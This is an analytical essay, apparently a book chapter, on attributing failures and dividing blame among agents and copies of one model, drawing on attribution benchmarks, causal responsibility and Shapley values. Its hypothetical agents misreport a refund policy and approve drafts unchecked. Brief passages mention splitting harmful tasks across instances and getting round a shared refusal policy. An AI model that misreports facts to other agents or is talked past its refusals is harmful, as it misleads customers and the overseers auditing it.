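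Adoption appears to have been slow. In the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues described digital identities for agents, including identifiers that distinguish conversations with the same model, as being at an early stage. They thought it too soon to tell whether these would work at scale. In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues wrote that there was still no deterministic way to tell individual agents apart among thousands with the same structure. Industry standards such as SPIFFE, which they discuss, identify the running server or software container, so they help little when one server handles many conversations. These are researchers' judgements, not counts of companies that issue IDs, so some companies may have good private schemes.

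### The decisive error

An ID can show which instance sent the promise. To find out what went wrong before that, engineers use *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent and the step that made a multi-agent task fail. They work from a trace, a record of which agent acted at each step and what it wrote.

A long trace usually contains many small mistakes, most of them harmless. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. An incomplete search does not count if a later agent notices and searches again. When several errors combine and no single correction would have reversed the failure, the decisive error is the one whose correction would have reduced it most.

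Suppose a customer who isn't in the loyalty scheme asks Ava for a refund on a $300 order that arrived 45 days ago. The policy allows refunds for 30 days, or for 60 days if the customer belongs to the scheme. Three instances of the same model handle the request. Agent 1 talks to the customer, agent 2 looks up the policy, and agent 3 checks drafts against the policy and the customer's record.

| Step | Agent | Action | Effect of correcting the step |
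|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Asks agent 2 for the refund rule | No clear mistake to correct |
| 2 | Agent 2 | Reports "refunds within 60 days" and leaves out that this is for members | Agent 1 would have refused the refund |
| 3 | Agent 1 | Drafts a promise of $300 | Reasonable, given the report |
| 4 | Agent 3 | Approves the draft without opening the policy | The draft would have gone back to agent 1 |
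| 5 | Agent 1 | Sends the promise | Reasonable, given the approval |

The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the outcome. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have prevented the promise, so the decisive error is agent 2's mistake at step 2.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. An error is not yet decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. Agent 3 had that job, so under this definition the answer changes to agent 3 at step 4.

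Both answers are useful. An engineer should fix agent 2 to get accurate summaries, or agent 3 to stop all kinds of bad drafts from going out. But they cannot both answer "which agent was responsible?", and if different contractors had supplied the two agents, each would prefer the definition of responsibility that cleared its own product.

The decisive error can come late even on Wang and colleagues' definition. They analyse a real trace in which three agents had to find a character missing from a short computer program. At step 8, an agent that browsed the web returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution based on them, and the system answered "k" when the missing character was a backtick. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fully repaired the failure.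 Step 12 was the decisive error because correcting it would have helped most.

### How well automated methods do

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried having language models do it. The researchers usually report two scores. *Agent accuracy* is the share of failures for which a method names the right agent, and *step accuracy* is the share for which it names the exact step. Naming the right step is much harder. In the refund trace, agent 1 acted at three of the five steps, so if the error had been at step 3, a method that chose step 1 would still have named the right agent. A random guess is right a third of the time with three agents, but only 2% of the time with 50 steps.

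Zhang and colleagues created the first widely used test, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 traces of failed attempts at tasks involving web browsing or general reasoning. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents behind 126 of the traces, and people designed the teams behind the other 58. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each trace. Arslan, in *Audit Without Verification* (2026), reports that the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and that some methods did worse than chance. Wang and colleagues report that step accuracy averaged about 15% on traces of around 10 steps and fell almost to zero on those of around 100.

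Attribution was difficult partly because the Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. In the refund case, an investigator with such a trace would see agent 2's "60 days" but not the policy document agent 2 had read, and could not tell whether agent 2 had misread the policy or the retailer had given it an old version. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

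Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems that includes the agents' inputs, their tool results and a working copy of each system. A method that searched the full traces for evidence correctly identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the information about how the system was set up, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Step accuracy fell more because a method can often guess the agent from its role, but finding the step requires knowing what information that agent had.

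With the working copies, investigators can test a suspicion by rerunning the system from the suspected step. Rerunning raised step accuracy to 33.3% and agent accuracy slightly, to 66.7%. These scores come from tests that gave the method the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 27.6% and agent accuracy was 60.6%. A retailer that knows its own refund policy can supply the correct answer, but someone investigating failed research may not know what the right result would have been.

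Wang and colleagues used the original Who&When traces and tried to make the language model reason about causes. Their method first lists every step that looks slightly wrong. It then links an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. Starting from the most suspicious step, it follows these links in both directions and estimates how much correcting each step would help. The benefit of correcting step i is S(i) − S(i − 1), where S(i) measures how close the outcome comes to the right answer after correcting steps 1 to i.

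With its best model on each set, the method found the right step in 67 of the 126 algorithm-generated traces (53.2%), which averaged about nine steps, and in 14 of the 58 hand-designed traces (24.1%), which averaged about 52 steps. The best of the five rival methods found it in 51 and 12, so the improvement is substantial on the short traces but only two traces on the long ones. The method also relies on a language model to predict the effect of each correction without running the system again, and those predictions can be wrong.

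The tests on both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. At the accuracy reported so far, automated attribution can suggest where an engineer should look first, but it would be a poor basis for charging anyone money. Wang and colleagues recommend it as an aid to human analysis, not as a way to decide who is accountable.

### When more than one answer is defensible

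These scores are calculated as if each failure had one right answer, but even experts often disagree about what it is. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

In, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that such disagreement reflects the nature of the failures rather than a defect in the labels. They hired three annotators with professional experience of AI systems, after interviews and trial annotations, and gave them 289 traces. Each annotator worked alone and judged every step, explaining what was wrong with it and what the agent should have done instead. In up to about 60% of cases, the annotators disagreed about which step failed. One reason is that people disagree about how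 an agent should approach a task. An analyst who expects an agent to search the web first will fault it for starting with code, while another will accept either approach.

People could disagree about the refund trace in the same way. Someone could argue that the earliest mistake was at step 1, where agent 1 should have told agent 2 that the customer was not a member, since a good manager gives a colleague the relevant facts. Someone else could reply that looking up the conditions was agent 2's job. The trace cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what each role required.

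Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all three annotators' judgements and ranks steps for repair by how many annotators faulted them, with the most-faulted first. The researchers report that language models, if asked several times, produce a range of attributions that match the experts' different views. They conclude that models scored low on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models were weak. That conclusion may go too far, because scores should improve somewhat whenever more answers count as right, and Chen and colleagues' results show that missing inputs also lowered the earlier scores. But the disagreement among experts is good evidence that a step accuracy of 100% would partly measure agreement with one person's expectations.

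Researchers also disagree about what to look for. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that some work looks for an agent and a step, while other work looks for a type of error, a faulty exchange between agents, or a flaw in the workflow's design. These differences make results hard to compare. They also matter for the refund case, where the fault could lie in the exchange itself. Agent 1 did not mention the customer's status, agent 2 did not mention the condition, and either remark would have been enough. Most methods assume that each failure has one cause, so they have to assign this one to a single agent. How to divide responsibility between the two agents is a separate problem.

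### When agents' reports mislead the investigator

If several companies run the agents, they may share no trace, only the reports each agent filed. Arslan tested what an AI auditor could learn from such reports. The experiment simulated a supply chain of six agents, from the certification of raw materials to delivery at a shop. All six ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 Mini in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another. Arslan planted a defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record, at one of the first five links, each equally often. An agent that raised an alarm could state in its report where it thought the defect had started. A different model then read the reports and named the origin.

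With GPT-4.1 Mini in the chain, the auditor found the right link in 26.0% of episodes from the reports and in 63.9% from the original documents. Random guessing would have given 20%. When the auditor worked from the reports, it named a link that at least one agent already suspected in 95% of episodes. None of the agents had suggested the right link in 59.5% of episodes, and in those the auditor was right only 4.1% of the time.

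The agents were biased towards suspecting the first link in the chain and named it constantly. The first link was the true origin in a fifth of all episodes, but in only 6.7% of those where no agent named the true origin, because some agent nearly always named the first link when it was at fault. Since all six agents ran on the same weights, their reports were not independent. If the weights incline one instance to suspect the first link, they may incline all six to do so, in which case agreement among them is weak evidence.

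With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain, the auditor was right about as often from the reports (63.2% of episodes) as from the documents (63.3%), because the agents suggested the right link much more often. In 7,996 episodes with no defect and no alarm, the auditor accused nobody. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes in one set of runs and 62.6% in another.

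Arslan then deleted only the line in each report that stated the suspected origin. In the GPT-4.1 Mini runs, this raised the auditor's accuracy by 41.2 percentage points when the agents had all missed the right link, and lowered it by 14.7 points when one of them had found the link. If p is the share of cases in which the agents all miss the right link, the net effect is 41.2p − 14.7(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 26%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the threshold is about 25%. A retailer that doesn't know how often its agents are wrong could keep their observations and suspicions in separate fields and have the investigator read the observations first.

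These chains were simulated and their defects were planted, so the exact percentages may not hold for real incidents. The effect recurred with other auditors, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a second simulation of software delivery, removing wrong suggestions helped even more, and removing correct ones did no clear harm.

### What "agent 2" refers to

Suppose everyone agrees that agent 2 made the decisive error in the refund trace. In a team of people, the manager could ask whether the clerk responsible was careless, retrain her or give the job to somebody more careful. But agents 1, 2 and 3 all run on the same weights. Agent 2 differs from the others in its role, which is to look up the policy, and its context, which contains the policy document and agent 1's request.

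If the scaffold had given agent 2's role and context to agent 3, agent 3 would have been just as likely to leave out the condition about members. Replacing agent 2 with a new instance would therefore not make the mistake less likely. To do that, an engineer has to change the instructions, the document, the way the agents exchange information, or the weights that all three share.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark already allows for this, because it attributes failures to functional components, which need not be separate agents. Of its 220 failures, 44 come from a system in which a single agent uses a set of tools. The attribution does not depend on whether agent 2 is a separate quasi-agent, though someone who follows Chalmers could still count it as one, since it has its own thread. If one instance had looked up the policy, drafted the promise and checked it, making the same mistakes in the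 same order, the decisive error would still have been at the policy step.

The label is still useful because it can lead to a person. If agent 2's instructions limited summaries to one line, whoever wrote them may have caused the omission. If the retailer had used another company's model for agent 2, the label would also identify a different set of weights and a different developer.

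## Dividing responsibility among thousands of contributors

In the refund trace, agent 2 left out the condition about members, and agent 3 approved the draft without checking it. Failure attribution picks one of the two. Another approach gives each contributor a number that measures how much its act mattered. These numbers are easy to calculate for thousands of contributors, but with copies of one model, they depend heavily on what the person calculating them counts as a separate contributor.

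### How close an act came to being decisive

The calculation starts from a *structural causal model*, a simplified description of a situation using variables and equations that connect them. The term is unrelated to AI models. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest fire with three variables, for lightning, a dropped match and the fire itself. Each is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the fire variable equals the larger of the other two. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the fire variable equals the smaller. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set the match variable to 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate the fire variable.

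Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an act's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome. An act is decisive if the outcome would not have happened without it, and it counts as a cause if it would be decisive after some changes, possibly none, to what others did. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. In a 6–5 election, each of the six votes for the winner is already decisive, so each has degree 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to bring the result to 6–5, so each vote has degree 1/6. If only decisive acts counted as causes, nobody would have caused the 11–0 victory, because the winner could have spared any one vote.

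The refund promise went out only because agent 2 and agent 3 both made mistakes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. A degree of 1 does not mean that an agent bears all of the responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has degree 1. So does each of the winner's supporters in a 100–99 election, although they can fairly say that they were not the only ones responsible.

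Suppose a payment company's server fails if it receives 1,000 or more requests in the same second. 1,500 instances of Ava each send it one request in the same second. The server fails, and shops that rely on it lose $90,000 in sales. No single request made the difference, because the other 1,499 were enough to cause the failure. One instance would be decisive only if 500 others had sent no request, leaving exactly 1,000. So k is 500 and each instance's degree of responsibility is 1/501, the same as each voter's in a 1,001–0 election.

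The order of events matters too. If the requests had arrived one after another, the last 500 would have reached a server that was already down. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's throw would have been enough to break the bottle, but it didn't, and its degree of responsibility is 0 in a causal model that represents who hit the bottle.

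These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a total. The 1,500 degrees here add up to 1,500/501, or nearly 3. If the retailer had run exactly 1,000 instances, every one would have been decisive, with a degree of 1, and the degrees would have added up to 1,000. A court that charged each contributor its degree multiplied by the loss would collect about $269,000 with 1,500 instances and $90 million with 1,000. Running more instances also lowers the degree of each, even though the damage to the server is the same. With 3,000 instances, each has a degree of 1/2,001.

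Halpern admits the definition is naive and suggests alternatives, such as halving the degree of responsibility for each change needed. Each instance's degree would then be 1/2^500, which is effectively zero. He also cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the definition does, and later ones suggesting that people also consider how many ways an act could have become decisive. Neither finding settles how anyone ought to divide responsibility among copies.

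### The shared policy as one cause

Suppose that the model's weights and the retailer's instructions together led all 1,500 instances to send a request at exactly six o'clock. The instances then followed a shared *policy* rather than each choosing that time independently. A policy in this sense is whatever determines what a model does in a given context, or how often it does it. Unlike the refund policy, it doesn't have to be written down.

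The modeler can add this shared policy to the causal model as one variable upstream of all the instances. Switching the policy off stops all 1,500 requests without any other change, so it has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the degree for each individual request is still far below 1.

Adding the policy also raises the instances' own degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern count only the facts that change, so holding an instance to what it actually did does not add to the count. If the policy is switched off, which is one change, 999 instances can still be held to the requests they really sent, while another 500 follow the policy and stay silent. The one remaining instance is then decisive, and its degree rises from 1/501 to 1/2.

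That scenario is peculiar, because 999 instances send requests that the policy no longer calls for. Chockler and Halpern allow a version of their definition that excludes unreasonable scenarios. If an instance can fail to send a request, perhaps because it crashes, but can never send one that the policy doesn't call for, its degree of responsibility goes back to 1/501. If no instance can depart from the policy at all, no single instance can become decisive, so each has degree 0 and only the policy is a cause. So an instance's degree can be 1/2, 1/501 or 0, depending on how independent of the shared policy we assume it is.

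Halpern finds the same sensitivity in block voting. Suppose one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If neither can split a block, the larger voter's degree of responsibility is 1 and the smaller voter's is 0, because the three votes could never have changed the result. If they can split their blocks, the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2, because the larger voter could have divided the eight votes 4–4, which would have made the three decisive. The same would apply to two retailers that sent the server 1,200 and 300 requests. The smaller retailer would bear no responsibility if the larger one's instances can only act as a block, but would bear some if they can act separately.

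Halpern regards this as an advantage, since it shifts the argument to which description of the world is better. That is fair for forest fires, where people mostly agree on the variables, but with copies of a model the choice of variables is itself in dispute. An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure should include the shared policy as a variable, because it is the only one whose change would have prevented the last failure by itself.

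### What the contributor knew

A contributor may have had no way of knowing what its act would do. Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* as expected responsibility, which is the average of the act's degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

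Suppose the retailer's manager approved the six o'clock instructions believing there was a 90% chance that 200 instances would be running and a 10% chance that 1,500 would. With 200 instances, the server stays up, so the approval has a degree of responsibility of 0. With 1,500, the approval is decisive and has a degree of 1. The manager's degree of blame is therefore 0.1. For one instance with the same information, it is 0.1 × 1/501, or about 0.0002.

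The degree of blame depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he believed, but high given what he should have believed. If the retailer had advertised a sale starting at six, the manager should have expected 1,500 instances, which raises the blame to 1. An instance of Ava would normally have an order and a complaint in its context, but no information about how many other instances were running. Given that context, its degree of blame would be close to 0.

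Beliefs formed afterwards can also be useful, especially when a contributor only made harm more likely. In another of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches one, the chance that the spraying made the difference is one third, so Joe's share of a $300 loss is $100. A vague line in the retailer's instructions that raised the rate of forbidden $300 promises from 2% to 3% would similarly account for $100 of each, assuming the line never prevented a promise.

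### What a group could have prevented

Measuring blame one agent at a time can excuse everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too. Each is right that his own catch made almost no difference to the chance of disaster, but the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

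Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with *group blameworthiness*, which depends on what a group could have prevented and at what cost. They compare the probability of the harm as things stood with its probability under some alternative that the group could have arranged. They then reduce the difference if the alternative was expensive:

group blameworthiness = (drop in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N

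N sets how much weight costs receive, and the group's score is the highest figure that any of its alternatives gives. Suppose that coordinating would have cut the chance of a server failure from 90% to 10%, and that N is 1,000. If coordinating would have cost 100, the group's blameworthiness is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, where 0.8 is the reduction in risk and 0.9 is the share of N left after subtracting the cost. If it would have cost 950, the figure is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Fishermen with no common language are like the second case, and so are instances that cannot communicate. A group that includes the retailer is much more blameworthy, because the retailer could have spread the requests out to about 150 a second by adding one instruction to wait a random number of seconds, up to ten.

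To divide a group's blame among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions:

- The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Renaming the agents makes no difference.
- If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another, its share in that scenario is at least as large.

The mathematician Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only one rule satisfies such conditions, the *Shapley value*, which economists use to divide joint gains and costs. If g(S) is the blameworthiness of a group S and there are n agents in all, then

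share of agent j = the sum, over every group S that includes j, of [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [g(S) − g(S without j)]

where |S| is the number of agents in S. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Line the agents up in a random order and add them to the group one at a time. An agent's share is the amount by which its arrival raises the group's blameworthiness, averaged over all possible orders.

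The server failure is a simple example if one leaves out the retailer and assumes that coordination takes no effort. The server fails only if the developer releases the model and at least 1,000 of the 1,500 instances send a request. The developer alone could have prevented the failure, and so could any 501 instances, since only 999 would have been left. A group that could have prevented the failure has blameworthiness 1, and any other group has 0. In each random order, all the blame therefore goes to the agent who, by joining the group, first makes it able to prevent the failure.

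The developer takes the blame if no more than 500 instances come before it in the line. It is equally likely to be in any of the 1,501 places, and it takes the blame in 501 of them, so its share is 501/1,501, or about 33.4%. The instances divide the other 66.6% equally, which gives each about 0.04%. If the model behind the 1,500 instances counts as one player, there are only two players. Either could have prevented the failure, so whichever comes first takes the blame, and each has a share of one half. The developer's part of the $90,000 then rises from about $30,000 to $45,000.

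More generally, if the failure requires t of n equal players besides the developer, the developer's share is (n − t + 1)/(n + 1). One can group the same 1,500 instances in other ways, for instance by the server they run on:

| How the 1,500 instances are counted | Number needed for the failure | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 single instances | 1,000 | 501/1,501 ≈ 33.4% |
| 15 groups of 100 | 10 | 6/16 = 37.5% |
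| 3 groups of 500 | 2 | 2/4 = 50% |
| 2 groups of 750 | 2 | 1/3 ≈ 33.3% |
| One model | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |

The requests, the server and the developer's conduct are the same in every row, so the division of blame changes only because the number of agents does. Counting the developer as more than one player also changes it. If two of the developer's departments both had to approve the release, and each counts as a player beside the model, then each of the three players has a one-third share and the company's total rises to two thirds.

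None of Friedenberg and Halpern's conditions rules this out. Their causal models include a list that assigns each action to an agent, so someone has to decide who the agents are before doing any of the mathematics. A developer would understandably want to write that list itself.

Friedenberg and Halpern's treatment of costs changes the result of the simple example. The figure of 33.4% assumes that any 501 instances could have agreed, at no cost, to hold back. Instances that run separately and cannot communicate could not have done so. If only groups that include the developer could have prevented the failure, the developer's share is 100%, however many instances there are. If the retailer is included again, it takes part of that share, because it could have changed the instructions. Friedenberg and Halpern likewise find that a person's share tends to be larger when acting differently would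 have cost them less. In their example of a committee that votes down a good bill, a member who could have switched sides at a cost of 500 has blameworthiness 0.120, while one whose cost was 2,000 has 0.073. With realistic costs, then, most of the blame goes to whoever could easily have changed the shared policy, and the number of instances matters much less.

Friedenberg and Halpern report an argument by David Cooper that collective responsibility sometimes cannot be divided among individuals. A stew may be delicious because of how its ingredients combine, without any of them supplying a definite portion of the flavour. This seems right about the refund trace, where the fault lay partly in what two agents failed to tell each other. It is less convincing about 1,500 identical requests, which seem to contribute equal shares.

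### Contributions too small to notice

A server fails only past a threshold, but other harms grow a little with each contribution. Suppose that each of the 1,500 requests delays the service by one millisecond for 10,000 people. Nobody notices a single millisecond, but together the requests make each person wait a second and a half, which wastes more than four hours across all 10,000 people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made cases of this kind famous. He returned to them in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), after changing his mind about what they show. In the Drops of Water, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will serve all the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. In the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly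 increases the pain of each of a thousand victims, and the victims end up in agony.

If imperceptible effects do not count, nobody has a reason to pour in a pint, and none of the torturers does anything wrong. Parfit thought both conclusions absurd. He also argued against the premise. If a man's thirst cannot become less painful by an amount too small for him to notice, then no pint added to the cart, from the hundred-and-first to the thousandth, makes it less painful. A man who drinks a whole pint would then be no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint.

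Each torturer's act could be wrong for either of two reasons. One is that its tiny effects add up, so a torturer who slightly worsens the pain of a thousand people causes great suffering. The other is that he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, whatever his own act does. To decide between these explanations, Parfit imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a holiday, when no one else is at work but lightning has already half-primed the machines, as if half of the torturers had pressed their buttons. If it makes no moral difference whether a person adds to harm done by other people or by lightning, the act must be wrong because of its own effects.

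This view has more difficulty with threshold harms. If two men shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither man's shot makes things worse. Parfit once explained the wrong by saying that the two together harmed the victim. He took the responsible group to be the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That test excludes bystanders but, as he recognised, it does not identify a single group when more people act than necessary. In the server case, any 501 of the 1,500 instances would be a smallest group.

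By 1988 Parfit had concluded that "we never need to appeal" to what people together do. Each gunman tried to kill, or at least had reason to believe that he would, so we can blame him without working out whose bullet made a difference. If the gunmen had agreed in advance to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because his agreement made the other's shot likely. Parfit adds that "blame attaches only to individuals", because a group makes no decision beyond those of its members.

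Not all philosophers agreed with Parfit. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, examines the claim that if an act is wrong because of its effects, the only relevant effects are those of that particular act. Petersson denies that this is a truism, because "its effects" and "the effects of this particular act" need not refer to the same thing. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, begins with the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, after which many people suffered effects that were allegedly slight, painless and imperceptible. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, asks what people may do to defend themselves against attackers who would each inflict only a small harm. The operator of the slow server faces a mild version of that problem when considering whether to block all 1,500 instances, each of which has caused at most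 a millisecond's delay.

Parfit's later view works well for instances when harms add up. Each instance's act adds a total of ten seconds of waiting, and this follows without a theory of groups. For harms with a threshold, his view depends on what each agent intended or had reason to believe, and an instance of Ava may have had no reason to think that any other instance was running. His remark about groups also assumes that their members decide separately. Each of a thousand torturers could have refused independently, but 1,500 instances with the same weights and instructions may in effect make a single decision.

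### What it means for an instance to have acted otherwise

All of these accounts depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For an instance whose copies would all have done the same thing, this condition has two readings. On the *single-run* reading, only that instance's request fails to arrive, perhaps because software blocks it. The other 1,499 requests still arrive, and the server fails. On the *policy* reading, the instance doesn't send its request because whatever led it to do so was different. The same thing led the other instances to send their requests, so they don't send them either, and the server keeps running.

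The two readings are different interventions in a causal model. The single-run reading changes the variable for one instance, and the policy reading changes the variable upstream of all instances. The right reading depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to block one request needs the single-run reading, because blocking it will not change the weights, while someone deciding how to train or instruct the model needs the policy reading.

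This matters even if the instances don't behave identically. Suppose 2,000 instances are running and the policy gives each a 75% chance of sending a request, so about 1,500 do. Any instance that sent a request could easily not have done so by chance, and the server would still have failed. Lowering the chance to 40% for every instance would reduce the expected number of requests to 800 and make a failure practically impossible.

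Ignoring the difference leads to a tempting mistake. A conscientious agent that does not know how many others will act can estimate the chance that its own act will be decisive. If every number of other requests from 0 to 1,999 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that exactly 999 others will arrive, so an extra request has an expected cost of $90,000/2,000 = $45. But if the others are copies in the same situation, the number is likely to be close to either zero or 1,499, and very unlikely to be 999, so the expected cost of one request is almost nothing. Every instance could correctly calculate that its own request was harmless and still help to bring down the server.

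Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, avoids the mistake by asking Claude to imagine that 1,000 different users have sent it the same message. Because so many people with different intentions write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can answer. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases. Some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use its help to harm others.

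For a question like the one about chemicals, thinking in policies gives the same verdict as thinking carefully about a single reply. Suppose an answer is worth $1 to each of 999 users and lets the last one do $10,000 of damage. A policy of answering has a net value of −$9,001, and a single answer to an unknown user has an expected value of −$9.001. Imagining all 1,000 users makes the rare bad one hard to overlook. The two methods give different verdicts when the effects of different replies combine, as in the server case. Anthropic mentions the related danger that a user may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. If the user sent the pieces to different instances, only a policy covering all the instances would prevent the whole task.

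The same document tells Claude to consider its "counterfactual impact" when weighing possible harms, for instance whether the information is freely available elsewhere. When there are many copies, this factor has to be applied to the policy they all follow rather than to one instance's choice. Otherwise each instance could reason that refusing is pointless because the user can open a new conversation and ask another. Thompson rejected this excuse when officials used it about their colleagues, and it is a worse excuse when an instance uses it about copies of itself.

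*Claude's Constitution* also asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that people have needed to seize power illegitimately. If enough soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate, the attempt fails. This protection works partly because some people will refuse even when others obey. Thousands of instances of one model vary much less. If their shared policy is to refuse, they may all refuse, but anyone who finds a way around that policy may get all of them to comply.

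This advice covers how Claude should decide, not who is to blame when a policy turns out badly. It also does not put every instance under one policy, because Claude is choosing how to respond to a given context. The 200 instances of Ava that made forbidden promises would come under the same policy as the other 9,800 only if the differences between their conversations were irrelevant.

### Answering for what one accepts

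Responsibility can be assigned without calculating shares. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) starts from the rule that no agent can make promises on behalf of another and derives the *Downstream Principle*: whoever receives something is responsible for choosing to accept and use it. A language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, the scaffold around it for acting on the model's reply, and each tool for allowing the scaffold's requests. The system's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it, while the end user has the final responsibility for having used the whole chain.

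Applying the principle to the server failure identifies something that each party could have checked. The scaffolds turned the model's replies into requests without a delay, the retailer ran them without a limit, and the payment company accepted more requests in one second than its server could handle. These judgements have an advantage over shares because they do not depend on how someone counts the instances, but they provide no way to divide $90,000.

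The principle also puts a heavy burden on the people at the end of the chain. In the refund trace, that is the customer, who accepted a promise from Ava and could not have known that agent 2 had misreported a rule. A retailer that receives a model cannot find a flaw in the weights by inspecting them, so it may have done nothing wrong in accepting the model. Burgess partly allows for this by keeping providers responsible for serious bugs and letting evidence of negligence change how blame is divided. But each such exception makes responsibility depend more on what each party could have known and prevented, as it does for Friedenberg and Halpern.

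Burgess rejects the idea of blaming copies for one another's actions. He compares an autonomous agent to a cloned human being, for whom the original is not responsible, and asks whether anyone would hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. The comparison is sound if the instance went wrong because of something in its own conversation, but misleading if the cause was the shared policy. A human clone lives a separate life and can come to reject what the original would have done, whereas the next instance of Ava will start from the same weights and instructions and will probably send another request at six o'clock.

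## When the acts of some instances show a fault in the model

The next instance of Ava will have the same weights as the last one, but whether it makes the same mistake depends on the mistake's cause. A *model-level fault* comes from the weights and can therefore appear in any instance. An *instance-level fault* comes from something particular to one run, such as its context or chance in sampling. The retailer has to decide from the 200 forbidden promises in its logs whether to complain to the developer, rewrite its own instructions or do nothing.

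### From a promise to a tendency

A promise is evidence of a fault in the model only if a faulty model would be more likely to make it than a sound one. Suppose that, with a certain kind of customer, a model that is too eager to please would promise a forbidden refund 20% of the time and a sound model 0.1% of the time. One promise then multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by 0.2/0.001 = 200. But if the instructions are so misleading that even a sound model would make the promise 19% of the time, one promise multiplies the odds by only 0.20/0.19, or about 1.05. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests. If an attack works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike, its success is no evidence of whether a model is safe.

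People reason this way about each other, which is why a push excused Abegail for stepping on your foot. Four things could have pushed an instance of Ava, and the retailer can test for each by running the conversation again with one change:

- Context: a customer may have pasted in a fake email from a manager. The retailer can delete the email.
- Persona: an instruction to play the warm and generous Ava may bring out behaviour that the model does not otherwise show. The retailer can remove the character and keep the refund rules.
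- Scaffold: the order-lookup tool may have returned the wrong purchase date. The retailer can correct the date.
- Chance in sampling: the software may have picked an unlikely token early in the reply. The retailer can repeat the conversation many times without changing anything.

Chance is a poor excuse for forbidden promises by a model that runs 10,000 times a night. The weights set the probabilities, so a 0.1% chance of making such a promise is as much a feature of the model as a 20% chance would be. Chance can explain why one instance made a promise and another with the same context did not. It is also a reason not to conclude from a single promise that the model makes them often.

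Repeating conversations also shows how much depends on the customer. Suppose 19% of 1,000 conversations ended in a promise. If each conversation ends in a promise in about 19% of its repeats, what the customers wrote made no difference. If 190 conversations always end in a promise and the other 810 never do, chance made no difference, and the retailer should look for something those 190 customers had in common.

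### Two instruction sheets

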